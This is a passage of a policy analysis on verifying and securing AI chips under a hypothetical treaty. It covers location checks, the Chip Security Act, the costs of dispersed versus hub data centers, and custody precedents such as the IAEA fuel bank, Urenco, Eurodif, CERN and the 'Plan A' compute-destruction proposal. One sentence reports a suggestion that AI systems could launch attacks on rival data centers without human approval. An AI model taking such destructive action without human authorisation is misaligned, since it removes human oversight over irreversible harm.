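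The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for location verification, puts its accuracy at about 50 miles (80 km). Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a figure of about 20 miles (32 km) at best from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center in Washington. Either would be accurate enough to show that a chip sold to Malaysia is not in Beijing, but not to detect that a technician had taken a tray to a warehouse across town.

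The accuracy of remote location checks also limits how many sites they can tell apart. If a chip at one site must never be mistaken for a chip at another, the circles of uncertainty around the sites can't overlap. With checks accurate to within 80 km, the circles around a thousand sites cover about 20 million square kilometres, more than the area of Russia. At 32 km they cover about 3.2 million, which would fit in China or the United States but not in most countries. The circles around ten hubs would fit in almost any country large enough to need that many. Remote location checks therefore suit hubs better, even though small sites have a greater need for a substitute for resident inspectors.

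They would still give useful warning of a seizure. A chip on a truck is switched off and can't respond, so if the government emptied a hundred sites, about 39,500 B300s would stop responding within a day or two. A single unresponsive tray is harder to interpret. At the failure rate of Meta's Llama 3 run, the example country's 395,000 chips would have almost 190 interruptions a day, most of them brief faults. Inspectors would need a deadline, perhaps of a few days, for the operator to bring the chip back online or show it to somebody.

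Nvidia already has a commercial version, its free monitoring software Fleet Intelligence. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia announced on November 30, 2026, that "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI chips) outside the United States must use it. The software combines data from the servers with signal delays and covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Even if all of those chips were B300s, they would be little more than 1% of the computing capacity that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start, according to Voltgrid News.

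### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon make such checks compulsory for American exports through the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department would have to write rules for tracking advanced chips after export, through either location checks or inventories. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) lists facility inspections, company statements and signals from the chip as three ways to comply with the draft.

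On December 3, 2026, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signalled support for a group of chip bills that committee members want in the annual defense bill, according to a report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal names the Chip Security Act as one of three bills and says House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them. The act was not yet law as of December 4.

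Supporters of location checks say the technology is nearly ready. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund points to working prototypes on H100s and argues that chipmakers could add the checks with a software update. It also expects better tracking to make it safer to sell chips to friendly countries, which would otherwise face broad restrictions. On privacy, it says companies would hold the location data and notify the government only if they had credible evidence that someone had diverted chips or tampered with the mechanism. Data centers with no outside connection could use audits or certificates instead.

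The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had said in private, but never in writing, that the company could do the tracking. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. Other trade groups fear that tracking would make American chips less competitive. They also want a test at global scale before any mandate. Supporters regard this demand as a way to delay the mandate, since nobody would run such a test without one.

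Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) makes the broader objection that some chips get past enforcement and that better algorithms reduce the need for the best chips. It recommends that governments combine hardware controls with limits on training and checks on who uses models through the cloud. Better algorithms would weaken a treaty's limits on chips in the same way.

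For a treaty, the Act would be useful but incomplete. It covers chips that leave the United States, not those in American data centers. Its location data would go to companies, but treaty partners would need to see the data themselves. The Act also explicitly does not require a kill switch or a mechanism that disables a chip outside an approved area. A government that seized its chips could therefore keep using them, and the other parties would learn only roughly where they were. The permitted alternatives to signals create another gap, because the dummy servers allegedly defeated checks like a single-day audit.

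## Commercial data on what splitting data centers costs

Dispersal would also make the permitted chips more expensive to use. Small sites need more staff, electricity and spare parts per chip. If each site has its own users, some chips sit idle while work queues at other sites. Commercial data give a rough measure of the running costs, but the loss from idle chips has to be calculated and could be just as large.

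### Construction, power and staff

Computing equipment is the largest part of a data center's cost, and chips cost much the same whatever the size of the site. According to Bank of America research cited by the Carnegie Endowment, computing equipment accounts for about 80% of capital spending. In the example country, the racks alone account for about half of the cost. So between a fifth and a half of the total could depend on the size of the site. If that part cost 20% more per megawatt at small sites, the country's data centers would cost 4% to 10% more overall.

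Published construction costs vary too much for other reasons to confirm or rule out a 20% premium for splitting data centers. CRE Daily's *Data Center Construction Costs Jump 21% Since 2024* gives a range of $8.9 million to $23.3 million per megawatt in the United States and Canada, excluding chips. KPMG's *Benchmarking CapEx and OpEx in the Global Data Centre Market* (2026) finds that construction costs 26% more in the United Kingdom than in Spain. Epoch AI puts the yearly cost of owning and running a 1-gigawatt AI data center at $8.5 million per megawatt, compared with $10.8 million in its earlier model of a 100-megawatt one. But the newer model also uses different servers and updated prices, so it's unclear how much of the difference comes from size.

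The pattern is clearer for electricity. A data center's power usage effectiveness (PUE) is its total electricity use divided by the amount that goes to computing equipment. At a PUE of 1.5, cooling and other overhead add 50% to the electricity used for computing. The table gives averages from *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability*, which the consultancy EY and the Borderstep Institute prepared for the European Commission in 2025 from operators' mandatory reports. The second column converts the sizes to H100-equivalents, using the example country's figure of 0.87 kW each.

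| Power for computing | H100-equivalents | Average PUE | Litres of water per kWh of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 500 kW | 115 to 575 | 1.63 | 0.19 |
| 500 to 1,000 kW | 575 to 1,150 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| 1 to 2 MW | 1,150 to 2,300 | 1.55 | 0.41 |
| 2 to 10 MW | 2,300 to 11,500 | 1.47 | 0.50 |
| Above 10 MW | Above 11,500 | 1.21 | 0.70 |

These averages probably exaggerate the effect of size, because large data centers are often newer and only 35% of European sites reported. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) found that new sites routinely reach 1.3 or better where the design and climate allow, so a new, liquid-cooled small site should do better than 1.64. Green Web Foundation's *What we've learned about the sustainability of data centres in Europe* adds that small sites are less wasteful than large providers had suggested, and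 that the largest sites use the most water per unit of computing.

Staffing costs depend mainly on the number of sites. One KPMG interviewee said it takes four employees to keep one person on shift all year, so a site with one technician and one guard always present would need eight employees, whether it had six racks or sixty. These employees might also be hard to find, since more than half of the operators Donnellan and colleagues surveyed had trouble filling jobs.

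Small sites also need proportionally more spare parts. Suppose that, on average, 2% of trays are out for repair at any time. A small site with 99 trays would be missing about two on average, but it would need four spares, or 4% of its trays, to be about 95% sure of covering its failures. A hub with 9,875 trays would need about 220 spares, or 2.2%, for the same confidence, because the share of trays out for repair varies less at a larger site.

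The next table combines these costs for the example country's million H100-equivalents. Electricity costs 8.34 cents per kWh and the chips run 71% of the time, as in Epoch AI's model. Each employee is assumed to cost $100,000 a year. A hub's staff and guards cost $5 million, roughly KPMG's figure for a 30-megawatt American site. Spare trays cost $168,000 each and last five years.

| Yearly cost | 1,000 sites of 1,000 | 100 sites of 10,000 | 10 hubs of 100,000 |
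|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity for cooling and other overhead | $289 million | $212 million | $95 million |
| Technicians and guards | $800 million | $80 million | $50 million |
| Spare trays | $134 million | $91 million | $74 million |
| Total | $1.22 billion | $383 million | $219 million |

The small sites cost about $1 billion a year more than the hubs, or 15% of the yearly capital cost of $6.6 billion. Staff account for three-quarters of the difference. If one technician and one guard on shift covered ten small sites, the difference would fall to about $280 million, but most sites would have nobody present when an alarm went off. Inspectors would face the same problem at these sites, so they and the site staff might share some of the work.

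### Where the savings level off

Sites much smaller than a hub already achieve most of the savings from consolidating. A hundred medium-sized sites cost only $164 million a year more than the ten hubs, about 2.5% of the capital cost. Each guard post at a medium-sized site also covers about 55 racks, ten times as many as a post at a small site.

Staffing costs per megawatt stop falling around the size of a hub. According to the same KPMG interviewee, a site can grow from 30 to 80 megawatts with people doing the same amount of work, but at 100 megawatts "you're into a different ballgame". Larger standalone sites also tend to need more gates, longer fences and more patrols. Guarding becomes cheaper per megawatt mainly on campuses, where several buildings share a gatehouse and a control room.

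Developers don't get all the savings that a large site could bring. McKinsey's *Scaling bigger, faster, cheaper data centers with smarter designs* notes that most build several copies of one building on a campus, each with its own backup systems. Large sites commonly use diesel generators of 3.5 to 4 megawatts. A hub with a single power system would need about 27 of them and one spare, which adds 4% to the number of generators. If the developer split the hub into four buildings, each would need seven generators and a spare, which adds 14%. A small site that needed only one smaller generator would have to buy a second as a spare, doubling the number.

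A treaty could therefore cap sites at the size of a hub without raising users' costs much. But the market is moving towards larger sites. In Uptime Institute's *Data Center Capacity Growth Trends* (2026), the share of facilities with at least 30 megawatts for computing rose from 12% in 2023 to 24% in 2026.

### Idle chips and waiting users

Suppose that the users of 100,000 H100-equivalents submit jobs that each need 1,000 of them for ten hours on average. A hub can run 100 such jobs at once. Ten sites a tenth of its size can run ten each, and a hundred small sites can run one each. Jobs arrive at random, their lengths vary widely, and each user has access to only one site. The average wait is then:

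W = C × S ÷ (c − a)

Here S is the average length of a job, c is the number of jobs the site can run at once, and a is the average number it is running. C is the chance that a new job arrives when the site is full, given by a formula that the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang devised for telephone exchanges. At 90% use, C is 22% for the hub and 67% for each of the ten sites. On average, the hub has room for ten more jobs, while each site has room for one.

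| Arrangement | Average wait at 70% use | Average wait at 90% use |
|---|---|---|
| One hub | Less than a second | 13 minutes |
| Ten sites a tenth of the size | 44 minutes | 6.7 hours |
| A hundred sites a hundredth of the size | 23 hours | 90 hours |

The total demand and the number of chips are the same in every row. Users of the ten sites wait longer because one site can have a queue while another has free chips. To bring the wait at 90% use back to about 13 minutes, each of the ten sites would need room for 14 jobs instead of ten, which means 40% more chips. Or the operators could turn work away until their chips were busy only about 59% of the time.

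At 70% use, a common assumption for AI data centers, the ten sites work tolerably well and the hundred small ones still don't. The hub's advantage would shrink if demand rose everywhere at once, since other sites would have no free chips to share. It would grow if job sizes didn't divide evenly into a small site's capacity. For example, a job that needs 600 H100-equivalents leaves 400 idle at a small site unless a smaller job can use them, while a hub could run 166 such jobs with almost no chips idle.

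Shared scheduling would remove most of these losses by sending each job to whichever site was free. The hundred small sites would then serve jobs of this size almost as well as the hub. But each job's data would have to be sent to the site too, and dispersal delays a breakout only if the links between sites are slow. At the limit suggested earlier, 200 megabits per second, one terabyte takes 11 hours to arrive, longer than the average job. Operators could keep copies of common models and datasets at every site, but not of each user's own data.

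### What a year's delay costs

A June 2026 Carnegie Endowment model helps compare these losses by estimating the value of a hypothetical 100-megawatt AI data center over twelve years of operation. It assumes new chips every four years and 70% utilization. For an American site worth roughly $10 billion, a year's delay in opening costs about $550 million, or 5.5% of its value. The first five rows below come from the model. The last row is an inference. In the model, 5% more revenue would raise the site's value by about 8.5%, and the row assumes that 5% less would lower it by as much.

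| Change | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| Opening a year late | $550 million |
| Electricity at twice the price | $441 million |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Opening three months late | $178 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |
| 5% less revenue | About $850 million |

On these figures, the extra electricity at small sites matters little. Going from a PUE of 1.21 to 1.64 raises electricity use by about 36%, which would cost $157 million. Opening a small site three months sooner would more than make up for this. Even if electricity also cost 50% more per unit at small sites, the value would fall by only about another 3%.

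Idle chips matter much more. If splitting the pool reduced chip use from 70% to 66.5%, revenue would fall by 5%, a larger loss than from a year's delay. Drafters who wanted a dispersed layout would therefore help users more by letting sites share work than by subsidising their power.

The authors call their conclusions tentative, and their revenue figures assume a strong market and a continuing supply of new chips, both of which a halt would change. The model also applies to new construction, while most permitted chips would already be in working data centers. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that a 100-megawatt site earns nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity. At that rate, an 87-megawatt hub would lose roughly $170 million for each month its chips were switched off during a move to smaller sites.

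### Commercial reasons to spread out

Companies already accept some of the costs of splitting because they can't get enough power in one place. Area Development's *2026 Data Center Outlook* reports that two-to-four-year waits for a grid connection are now common in the main American markets. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that a 100-megawatt American site takes 30 months to start operating if it waits for the grid, and 18 if it generates its own power at first. Large turbines can take two to three years or more to arrive, but smaller ones are available sooner. A site of 1,000 H100-equivalents needs less than 1.5 megawatts in total, so it could use small generators or the spare capacity of an existing connection.

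There is little direct evidence that small sites open sooner. In India, the Carnegie Endowment found that two recent projects of about 80 and 134 megawatts take around three and a half years, while older and smaller projects mostly took two to three. The older projects may have been faster because they faced shorter queues, not because they were smaller. Each of a thousand small sites would also need its own permits, and local opposition could delay many of the sites.

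Separate sites also protect users from local failures. Suppose that every site, large or small, is out of service for one random day a year. The average loss of computing is the same in both layouts, but losing one hub removes a tenth of the country's capacity at once. With a thousand sites, about three would be down on a typical day, and no more than seven on 99% of days. To keep an essential service running through these failures, an operator would need a reserve of about 0.7% with small sites and at least 10% with hubs. The smaller reserve offsets part of the loss from split pools, but only for services that can switch quickly to another site.

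### Which work suits small sites

Small sites are well suited to running existing models for nearby users, especially for live translation, robots and other services that need a quick reply. They can also handle modest research, such as adapting a model to medical texts or testing a new method on a few hundred chips. They are poorly suited to training very large models or running large simulations whose parts must exchange results at every step. Methods that need less communication are making large training runs easier to split, but they would also help a government that broke the agreement. Sieker (2025) makes a similar distinction in *Built for Purpose?*, saying that the initial training of a large model usually needs one site, while reinforcement learning and running models can use several.

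### Europe's factories and gigafactories

The European Union is choosing between data center sizes for commercial and political reasons. Its 19 AI Factories have up to 25,000 H100-equivalents each. The largest would draw about 22 megawatts at the example country's rate, which puts them in the group with the lowest energy overhead. A site of that size would take about 46 days to complete a run of 10^26 operations, and a government would have to combine four to match a hub.

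The planned gigafactories are at least as large as the example's hubs. In July, EuroHPC JU, which runs the Union's shared supercomputers, invited bids for up to seven, two more than originally planned (*The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026). The Union lets bidders choose one site or several, even in different countries. EuroHPC JU planned to select the winners in early 2027 and have the gigafactories operating within 18 months.

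That schedule may slip. According to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), bidding for one of the two lots closed on December 3, 2026, but the deadline for the other was extended to February 4, 2027, because governments needed more time to approve their budgets. Each gigafactory must have at least three to four times as many of the most advanced processors as the most powerful AI Factories.

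Sieker doubts that Europe has enough customers to fill sites this large. Only leading AI companies have enough work to fill one alone, and in October 2025 Europe had one such company, Mistral. Sieker therefore recommends combining the demand of many smaller companies and universities. A hub saves money only if its chips are busy, and a half-empty gigafactory could waste more money than a full AI Factory spends on extra cooling and staff.

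Combining demand on existing sites also takes work. In April 2026 the European Union opened a separate call, EuroHPC JU's *Cooperation of Artificial Intelligence Factories and Factories Antennas* (2026), to make the AI Factories work together technically and procedurally. If 19 sites under one programme need this coordination, a thousand sites with different owners would need much more.

### Remote access to a hub

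Owners who had to move their chips to a hub could keep most of the benefit by using them remotely. European researchers already apply for time on shared supercomputers, often in another country, and use them remotely. The Carnegie Endowment says the delay between a user and a distant server is not significant for most current uses of AI. A signal takes about 10 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km through fiber and back.

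Some owners would gain from the move. Running their chips would take about a quarter less electricity if the PUE fell from 1.64 to 1.21, and they could trade computing time with other users. A laboratory that owned 100 H100-equivalents could trade ten days on its own chips for one day on 1,000. A training run that lasted the whole day would use up to about 9 × 10^22 operations, so it would require approval under the draft treaty.

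Remote access works less well for users with large or confidential datasets. Sending 100 terabytes to a hub over a 1-gigabit connection takes more than nine days, though a courier could deliver the disks sooner. A hospital might be unable to let its records leave the building. Exempting such users would be simplest below the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, because they would not have to move their chips to a hub.

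Owners would also depend on the hub's operator and on the government that controls access. The Carnegie Endowment warns that foreign providers might restrict access in a crisis. A domestic operator could also put larger customers first when chips were scarce. A promise of remote access is therefore worth more if it guarantees each owner a set number of chip-hours every month and compensation for any shortfall.

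## Precedents for custody by a neutral country or several states

Users who reach a hub over a network don't need it to be in their own country. The chips could be kept abroad, owned jointly by several governments, or run by an international organisation. Any of these arrangements could make it harder for one government to seize its own hubs, without the expense of a thousand small sites. But each gives somebody else power over the chips, usually the host country.

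### Who could seize a hub and who could switch it off

In the simplest arrangement, a government or its companies own the chips but keep them in a data center in a third country. The host's police can enter the data center at any time, and the owner can't bring the chips home without the host's consent or a military operation. A hub's racks would fill a large American military transport plane about 11 times, so the number of flights would be a minor problem compared with getting the planes in and out.

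The owner could still misuse the chips without moving them, by starting a prohibited training run over the network as any cloud customer starts a job. Keeping the chips abroad therefore protects the other parties only if someone at the site can see what the chips are doing and cut the power.

When several states own a hub jointly, their shares determine who pays, who votes and who gets computing time, but don't stop the host state from taking over the hub. A co-owner abroad can switch off the chips only if the agreement gives it a technical means to do so.

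An international body could also operate the hub with its own staff, who would hold the passwords and could shut the chips down on the body's instructions. The host would have to expel the staff to take control, which would at least make the breach obvious. Such bodies usually have legal immunity from confiscation but no army to enforce it.

Dual control means that two parties must both consent to an action. If it covers both the use and the removal of chips, either party can stop their use by refusing, and neither can lawfully take them away without the other's consent. Britain and the United States had a mechanical version around 1960, when launching an American Thor missile from a British base required a key from each country's officer. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) describes a cryptographic version for chips, in which a training run can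 begin only after all the parties have approved it.

| Arrangement | Who could seize the chips | Who could switch them off |
|---|---|---|
| Hub on the owner's soil | The owner's government | The owner, or other parties by force |
| Hub in a third country | The host, or another country that invades it | The host, or the owner remotely |
| Joint ownership | The state where the hub stands | That state, or co-owners with a technical means |
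| International operator | The host, after expelling the staff | The operator or the host |
| Dual control of use | Whoever holds the building, but the chips need both approvals to run | Either party, or the host |

Dual control can be added to any of the other arrangements. How well it works depends on how long each approval lasts. If approvals lasted a day, a hub could perform at most about 9 × 10^24 operations after one party refused to renew, which is less than a tenth of a run of 10^26 operations. If they lasted 30 days, the hub could finish two such runs. But with daily approvals, a broken cable or a lost key could idle a $3.3 billion data center by the next morning.

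### Plan A's data centers abroad

Plan A combines foreign sites with switches that a rival controls. In the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo calls the result "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States and China would each be able to destroy the data centers the other had built since the agreement. If the agreement collapsed, neither would keep the chips it had added.

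Under one proposal, American chips would stop working unless they kept receiving a code from China, and Chinese chips would need one from the United States. The United States might also build its new data centers in Mongolia, and China might build its own in Canada. In a crisis, each power could send forces to seize the other's sites, but Kokotajlo expects the staff would destroy the chips first.

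Placing the chips abroad is meant to avoid attacks on either power's home territory. A Chinese missile strike on data centers in northern Virginia could start a world war, whereas losing machines in Mongolia might not, though Kokotajlo concedes that it still could.

Using the two methods together leaves a gap. China would hold the codes for the American chips, and its forces would be the closest to them. If the staff in Mongolia failed to destroy a hub in time, China would have the chips and the means to run them. Belfield's version of dual control would close this gap, because the chips would also need American approval to run.

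Mongolia also has only two neighbours, China and Russia. Land freight, fiber cables and aircraft bringing spare parts all have to cross one of them. Acting together, China and Russia could therefore cut off the American sites without using force. This would be a milder sanction than destroying the sites and easier to reverse, but they could also use it in a dispute over tariffs. Electricity is another difficulty, because the computing hardware in the example country's ten hubs would draw 870 megawatts, perhaps half the capacity of Mongolia's power system in the mid-2020s.

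Kokotajlo isn't committed to Canada and Mongolia and expects other countries to volunteer in return for money or influence. A host would gain some power because it could also destroy the data centers, and it might ask to inspect them or own a share. Astral Codex Ten lists data centers on their territory among the benefits that smaller countries would receive for following the rules, though they would be observers without a proper vote. A country that could destroy a superpower's data centers would probably not accept that status for long. Friedman objects that Plan A treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations when they are sovereign states that would bargain over access, security guarantees and many other terms.

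Investors might also object. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that markets would welcome a plan to put data centers in Mongolia under threat of Chinese bombing. The commenter guessed that announcing Plan A would cause a stock market crash 30% to 50% as large as the crash from dismantling the whole chip supply chain.

Moving every existing data center would be a much larger task, since almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Plan A's threat covers only new capacity. Countries would also keep chips in "cold storage", in proportion to what they owned before the agreement, and these chips would be exempt from destruction. Inspectors would have to guard them, because a government that broke the agreement could seize those stored on its own territory.

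### Whether a government would carry out the threat

In July 2026 a blogger's critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, argued that Plan A explains how governments could destroy each other's chips but not how they would settle disputes before reaching that point. It cites an episode in the scenario where a Chinese company develops AI that can keep learning on the job. American regulators consider this dangerous, but Chinese regulators don't. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until China agrees to a ban. The blogger points out that international agreements normally exist to replace such contests with rules, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system is meant to do.

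One of Plan A's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would gladly adopt a better structure. The author also argued that openness about research, together with the threat of destruction, would improve on the present situation even if governments had to handle disputes case by case. The blogger answered that the lack of a procedure could prevent an agreement, because no government would put its economy at a rival's mercy without knowing what would happen before the rival acted.

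The blogger also sees no clear trigger. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a missile launch, but the evidence of a dangerous AI project might be a disagreement among experts. Kokotajlo acknowledges in the interview that the danger could be ambiguous. His team worries most that regulators will approve something unsafe, though he thinks any plan to build superintelligence has this problem. Plan A addresses this by publishing research activity as it happens, so that rival companies and foreign governments can raise the alarm.

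A third objection is that the two economies may not depend equally on AI chips. If China's economy depended less on them, China might gain by provoking mutual destruction for reasons unrelated to AI safety. Kokotajlo wants destruction to harm whoever starts it, so that nobody does it over a trade dispute, but that works only if it would harm both sides.

A simple condition shows the difficulty. Suppose that letting a rival's project continue has a chance p of causing a loss D, while destroying its chips and suffering retaliation costs L for certain. The government has reason to act only if:

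p × D > L

Kokotajlo expects L to grow as more of the economy depends on AI. The threat would therefore become less credible over time unless p or D also grew. A country with a small L could make the threat more credibly, but would also lose less by abusing it.

Forethought considers this unwillingness to act the greatest weakness of compute destruction. Fear of retaliation prevents a first strike in nuclear deterrence, but here it would stop a government from punishing a violation, because its own data centers would be destroyed next. Forethought adds that governments would also have to destroy chip factories and AI-run industry, or the violator could rebuild quickly. By 2040, that could mean destroying most of the physical economy.

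Forethought also disagrees with the blogger about who would benefit. In Plan A's scenario for 2040, the United States has 35% of the world's computing capacity and China has 20%. If both sides destroyed everything except their cold storage, the split would be 80% to 8%, so China would fall from more than half of America's capacity to a tenth. The blogger compares economic losses, while Forethought compares the chips left afterwards. China could lose less economically than the United States but be left with far fewer chips, and its leaders would have to decide which mattered more.

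Forethought suggests that AI systems could launch the attack without human approval if they detected a violation. This would remove the hesitation but make a false alarm much more dangerous. A third major power would add another complication. If American forces could reach some of Europe's chips and only Chinese forces could reach the rest, the United States would need China's help to destroy them all.

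Destruction might also come too late, since the violator could copy its model out of the data center first. Astral Codex Ten says that Plan A's sites would have such slow connections that copying a model out would take decades. Making a one-terabyte model take 20 years to copy would require limiting the connection to about 13 kilobits per second, enough to send users only around 400 tokens per second. That might be enough for a site used only for research, but not for one that served the public.

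Kokotajlo accepts that governments might back down. In one case he describes, a new American president believes that superintelligence is safe, other countries are unsure, and nobody wants to wreck the economy over a moderate risk, so the United States goes ahead. He argues that the world would still have gained several years to prepare.

### One joint project

Rivals could instead put their chips into a single project and run it together. They would have one place to inspect, all of them would have access, and they might not need to publish potentially dangerous research. But they would have to agree on every important decision, and the country that hosted the project could seize all the chips.

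Supporters often call custody by several states a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory. Belfield thinks the comparison works for cost, since both fields need equipment too expensive for most institutions to buy alone. He rejects it for rival states, because advanced AI has far more military value than particle physics and the risk of espionage would be very high. He calls a joint American-Chinese project "neither feasible nor desirable".

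Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and their companies. He models it on the programme that developed the F-35 fighter, which partner countries joined in three tiers depending partly on how much they paid. He considers such a partnership more legitimate and less prone to misuse than a purely national project, but less secure and harder to bring about. It could reduce the number of projects a treaty had to cover, but it would not affect China's chips, and the United States could still seize any hubs on its own soil.

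### Four precedents

Governments have tried most of these forms of custody with nuclear and scientific equipment.

| | What it holds or held | Where | Who owned it | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel bank | 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride | Kazakhstan | The IAEA | A Kazakh company, for the IAEA |
| Urenco | Enrichment plants using centrifuges | Britain, the Netherlands, Germany and the United States | The British and Dutch states and two German utilities | Urenco |
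| Eurodif | One large enrichment plant | France | French, Italian, Belgian, Spanish and Iranian shareholders | A French-controlled company |
| CERN | Particle accelerators | The Swiss-French border | CERN | CERN |

### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

The fuel bank is the closest precedent for keeping sensitive goods in a third country. It is meant to reassure countries that they can run nuclear power stations without building their own enrichment plants. If political problems cut off a country's supply, the country can buy reactor fuel material from the bank.

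The IAEA's board approved the uranium bank in December 2010. Kazakhstan signed the host agreement in August 2015, and the uranium arrived in late 2019, nine years after the approval. A similar timeline would far exceed the draft treaty's 120-day deadline. Donors gave $150 million to set the bank up and run it for 20 years, including $50 million from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit. Kazakhstan has no sea route to the suppliers, so the IAEA had to negotiate transit agreements with Russia and China. American data centers in Mongolia would also need transit permission from Russia and China.

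Kazakhstan is responsible for the safety and physical security of the IAEA's uranium store, and a company at Ust-Kamenogorsk operates it under Kazakh regulation. The IAEA owns the uranium, and IAEA property is legally immune from search and confiscation. To buy some, a country must show that it can't get fuel on the market or from another government. It must also have a comprehensive inspection agreement in force and no unresolved inspection problem before the IAEA's board. A country that qualifies pays the market price in advance.

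The IAEA's director general decides who receives the uranium by applying criteria that the board agreed beforehand, and Kazakhstan has no veto. Plan A's critic wanted rules of this kind. A chip hub could have similar rules for switching off one country's access, for example if inspectors had been unable to enter a site for 48 hours.

The bank has been through one political crisis, in January 2022, when deadly unrest spread across Kazakhstan and Russian-led troops entered at the government's request. There were no reports of interference with the uranium. This is only modest evidence that the host is reliable, because Kazakhstan would have gained little by taking the uranium. The stock contains about three tonnes of uranium-235, roughly 40 times the IAEA's significant quantity for low-enriched uranium, but Kazakhstan has no enrichment plant to make it usable in a weapon.

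A host that seized a working hub could start training the same day. Dual control could make the chips more like the fuel bank's uranium, because a host without the approval codes would have to defeat the locks before using the chips. Until engineers have tested whether such locks can withstand a determined government, a chip hub needs a more trustworthy host than the fuel bank does.

### Urenco and Eurodif

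Urenco and Eurodif both began as ways for European countries to share the cost of enriching uranium. They divided control very differently.

Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany founded Urenco under the Treaty of Almelo in 1970. The British and Dutch states each hold a third, and the German utilities E.ON and RWE share the rest. A committee of the three governments supervises inspections, secrecy and technology transfers. It decides unanimously, so each government can block a change it considers dangerous. Each country has a Urenco plant on its soil and could seize that plant, but not the others.

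Urenco's joint ownership has survived large political changes. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023, but Urenco's plant at Gronau continued to operate. The British government announced in 2013 that it wanted to sell its share, but no sale followed. Joint ownership makes sudden changes difficult, which is useful for an agreement meant to last decades.

Urenco's worst failure was a leak of knowledge, which happened without anyone seizing a plant. In the 1970s the engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor with access to centrifuge designs and took what he had learned to Pakistan. He became a leading figure in its enrichment programme and later sold centrifuge technology to other countries. The equivalent for a joint chip hub would be an employee who copied the model, and a partnership of several states has more employees from more countries to watch.

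Eurodif enriched all its uranium at one plant, at Tricastin in southern France. The plant opened in 1979 and used gaseous diffusion, an older method than centrifuges. France controlled the technology and the operation, and the partners received a right to part of the output.

Iran joined Eurodif in 1975 through a joint company with France. Iran held 40% of this company, which held 25% of Eurodif, so Iran's indirect stake was 10%. Iran also lent the French atomic energy commission $1 billion and expected enriched uranium in return.

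After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government cancelled most of the nuclear programme, stopped its payments and asked for the loan back. It later revived the programme and demanded its share of the uranium, which France refused to deliver. France made a first large repayment in 1986, while militants in Lebanon were holding French citizens hostage. The two governments reached a final settlement in 1991, and France repaid about $1.6 billion in total, including interest. Iran remained an indirect shareholder, but it never received any enriched uranium.

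France and Iran could each say that the other had broken its promises first. France had the advantage because the Eurodif plant was on its territory and it could stop deliveries. The loan gave Iran a financial claim but no way to operate or stop the plant. Iranian officials have since cited Eurodif as a reason to enrich uranium at home.

Eurodif suggests that joint ownership of a chip hub is risky for a partner without technical control. A country that paid for a tenth of a foreign hub could lose access after an election or a revolution, and might wait years for compensation. It would then have a strong reason to build a secret hub of its own. An agreement could reduce this danger by specifying what each shareholder receives if the partners fall out. For example, it could require the host to provide computing time at another hub, or an outside bank to hold money in reserve for the shareholder.

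### CERN

CERN is the best precedent for an international body that runs its own equipment. Twelve European states signed its founding convention in 1953. The convention bars work for military purposes and requires CERN to publish its results. Each member state has one vote in the council, including the hosts, Switzerland and France.

France and Switzerland, which host CERN, have agreed to treat its premises as inviolable. Their police and officials can enter only with the consent of CERN's management, and both countries must protect the site from outsiders. An AI hub would need similar terms, except that its managers could not refuse entry to inspectors. The hosts' promise to CERN has been easy to keep because neither country would gain much by seizing a particle accelerator.

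CERN has also dealt with departures. Spain left in 1969 and returned in 1983, and the laboratory kept running. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the council suspended Russia's observer status. It then let its cooperation agreement with Russia expire in November 2024, which affected several hundred scientists. CERN kept a separate agreement with an international institute at Dubna, near Moscow.

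An international operator could likewise withdraw a violator's access while the other countries continued to use the hub. This would give the parties a penalty stronger than a formal protest but milder than destroying everyone's chips. But CERN took more than two and a half years to apply this penalty fully, and a chip hub can complete a run of 10^26 operations in 12 days. So the operator's staff would need authority to suspend a job immediately, with the council reviewing the decision afterwards.

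### American-controlled campuses in the Gulf

Companies are already installing AI chips abroad under American supervision. In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements to build frontier AI data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The largest project, a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, could eventually hold more than four million H100-equivalents, assuming the example country's power use per chip and some power set aside for cooling.

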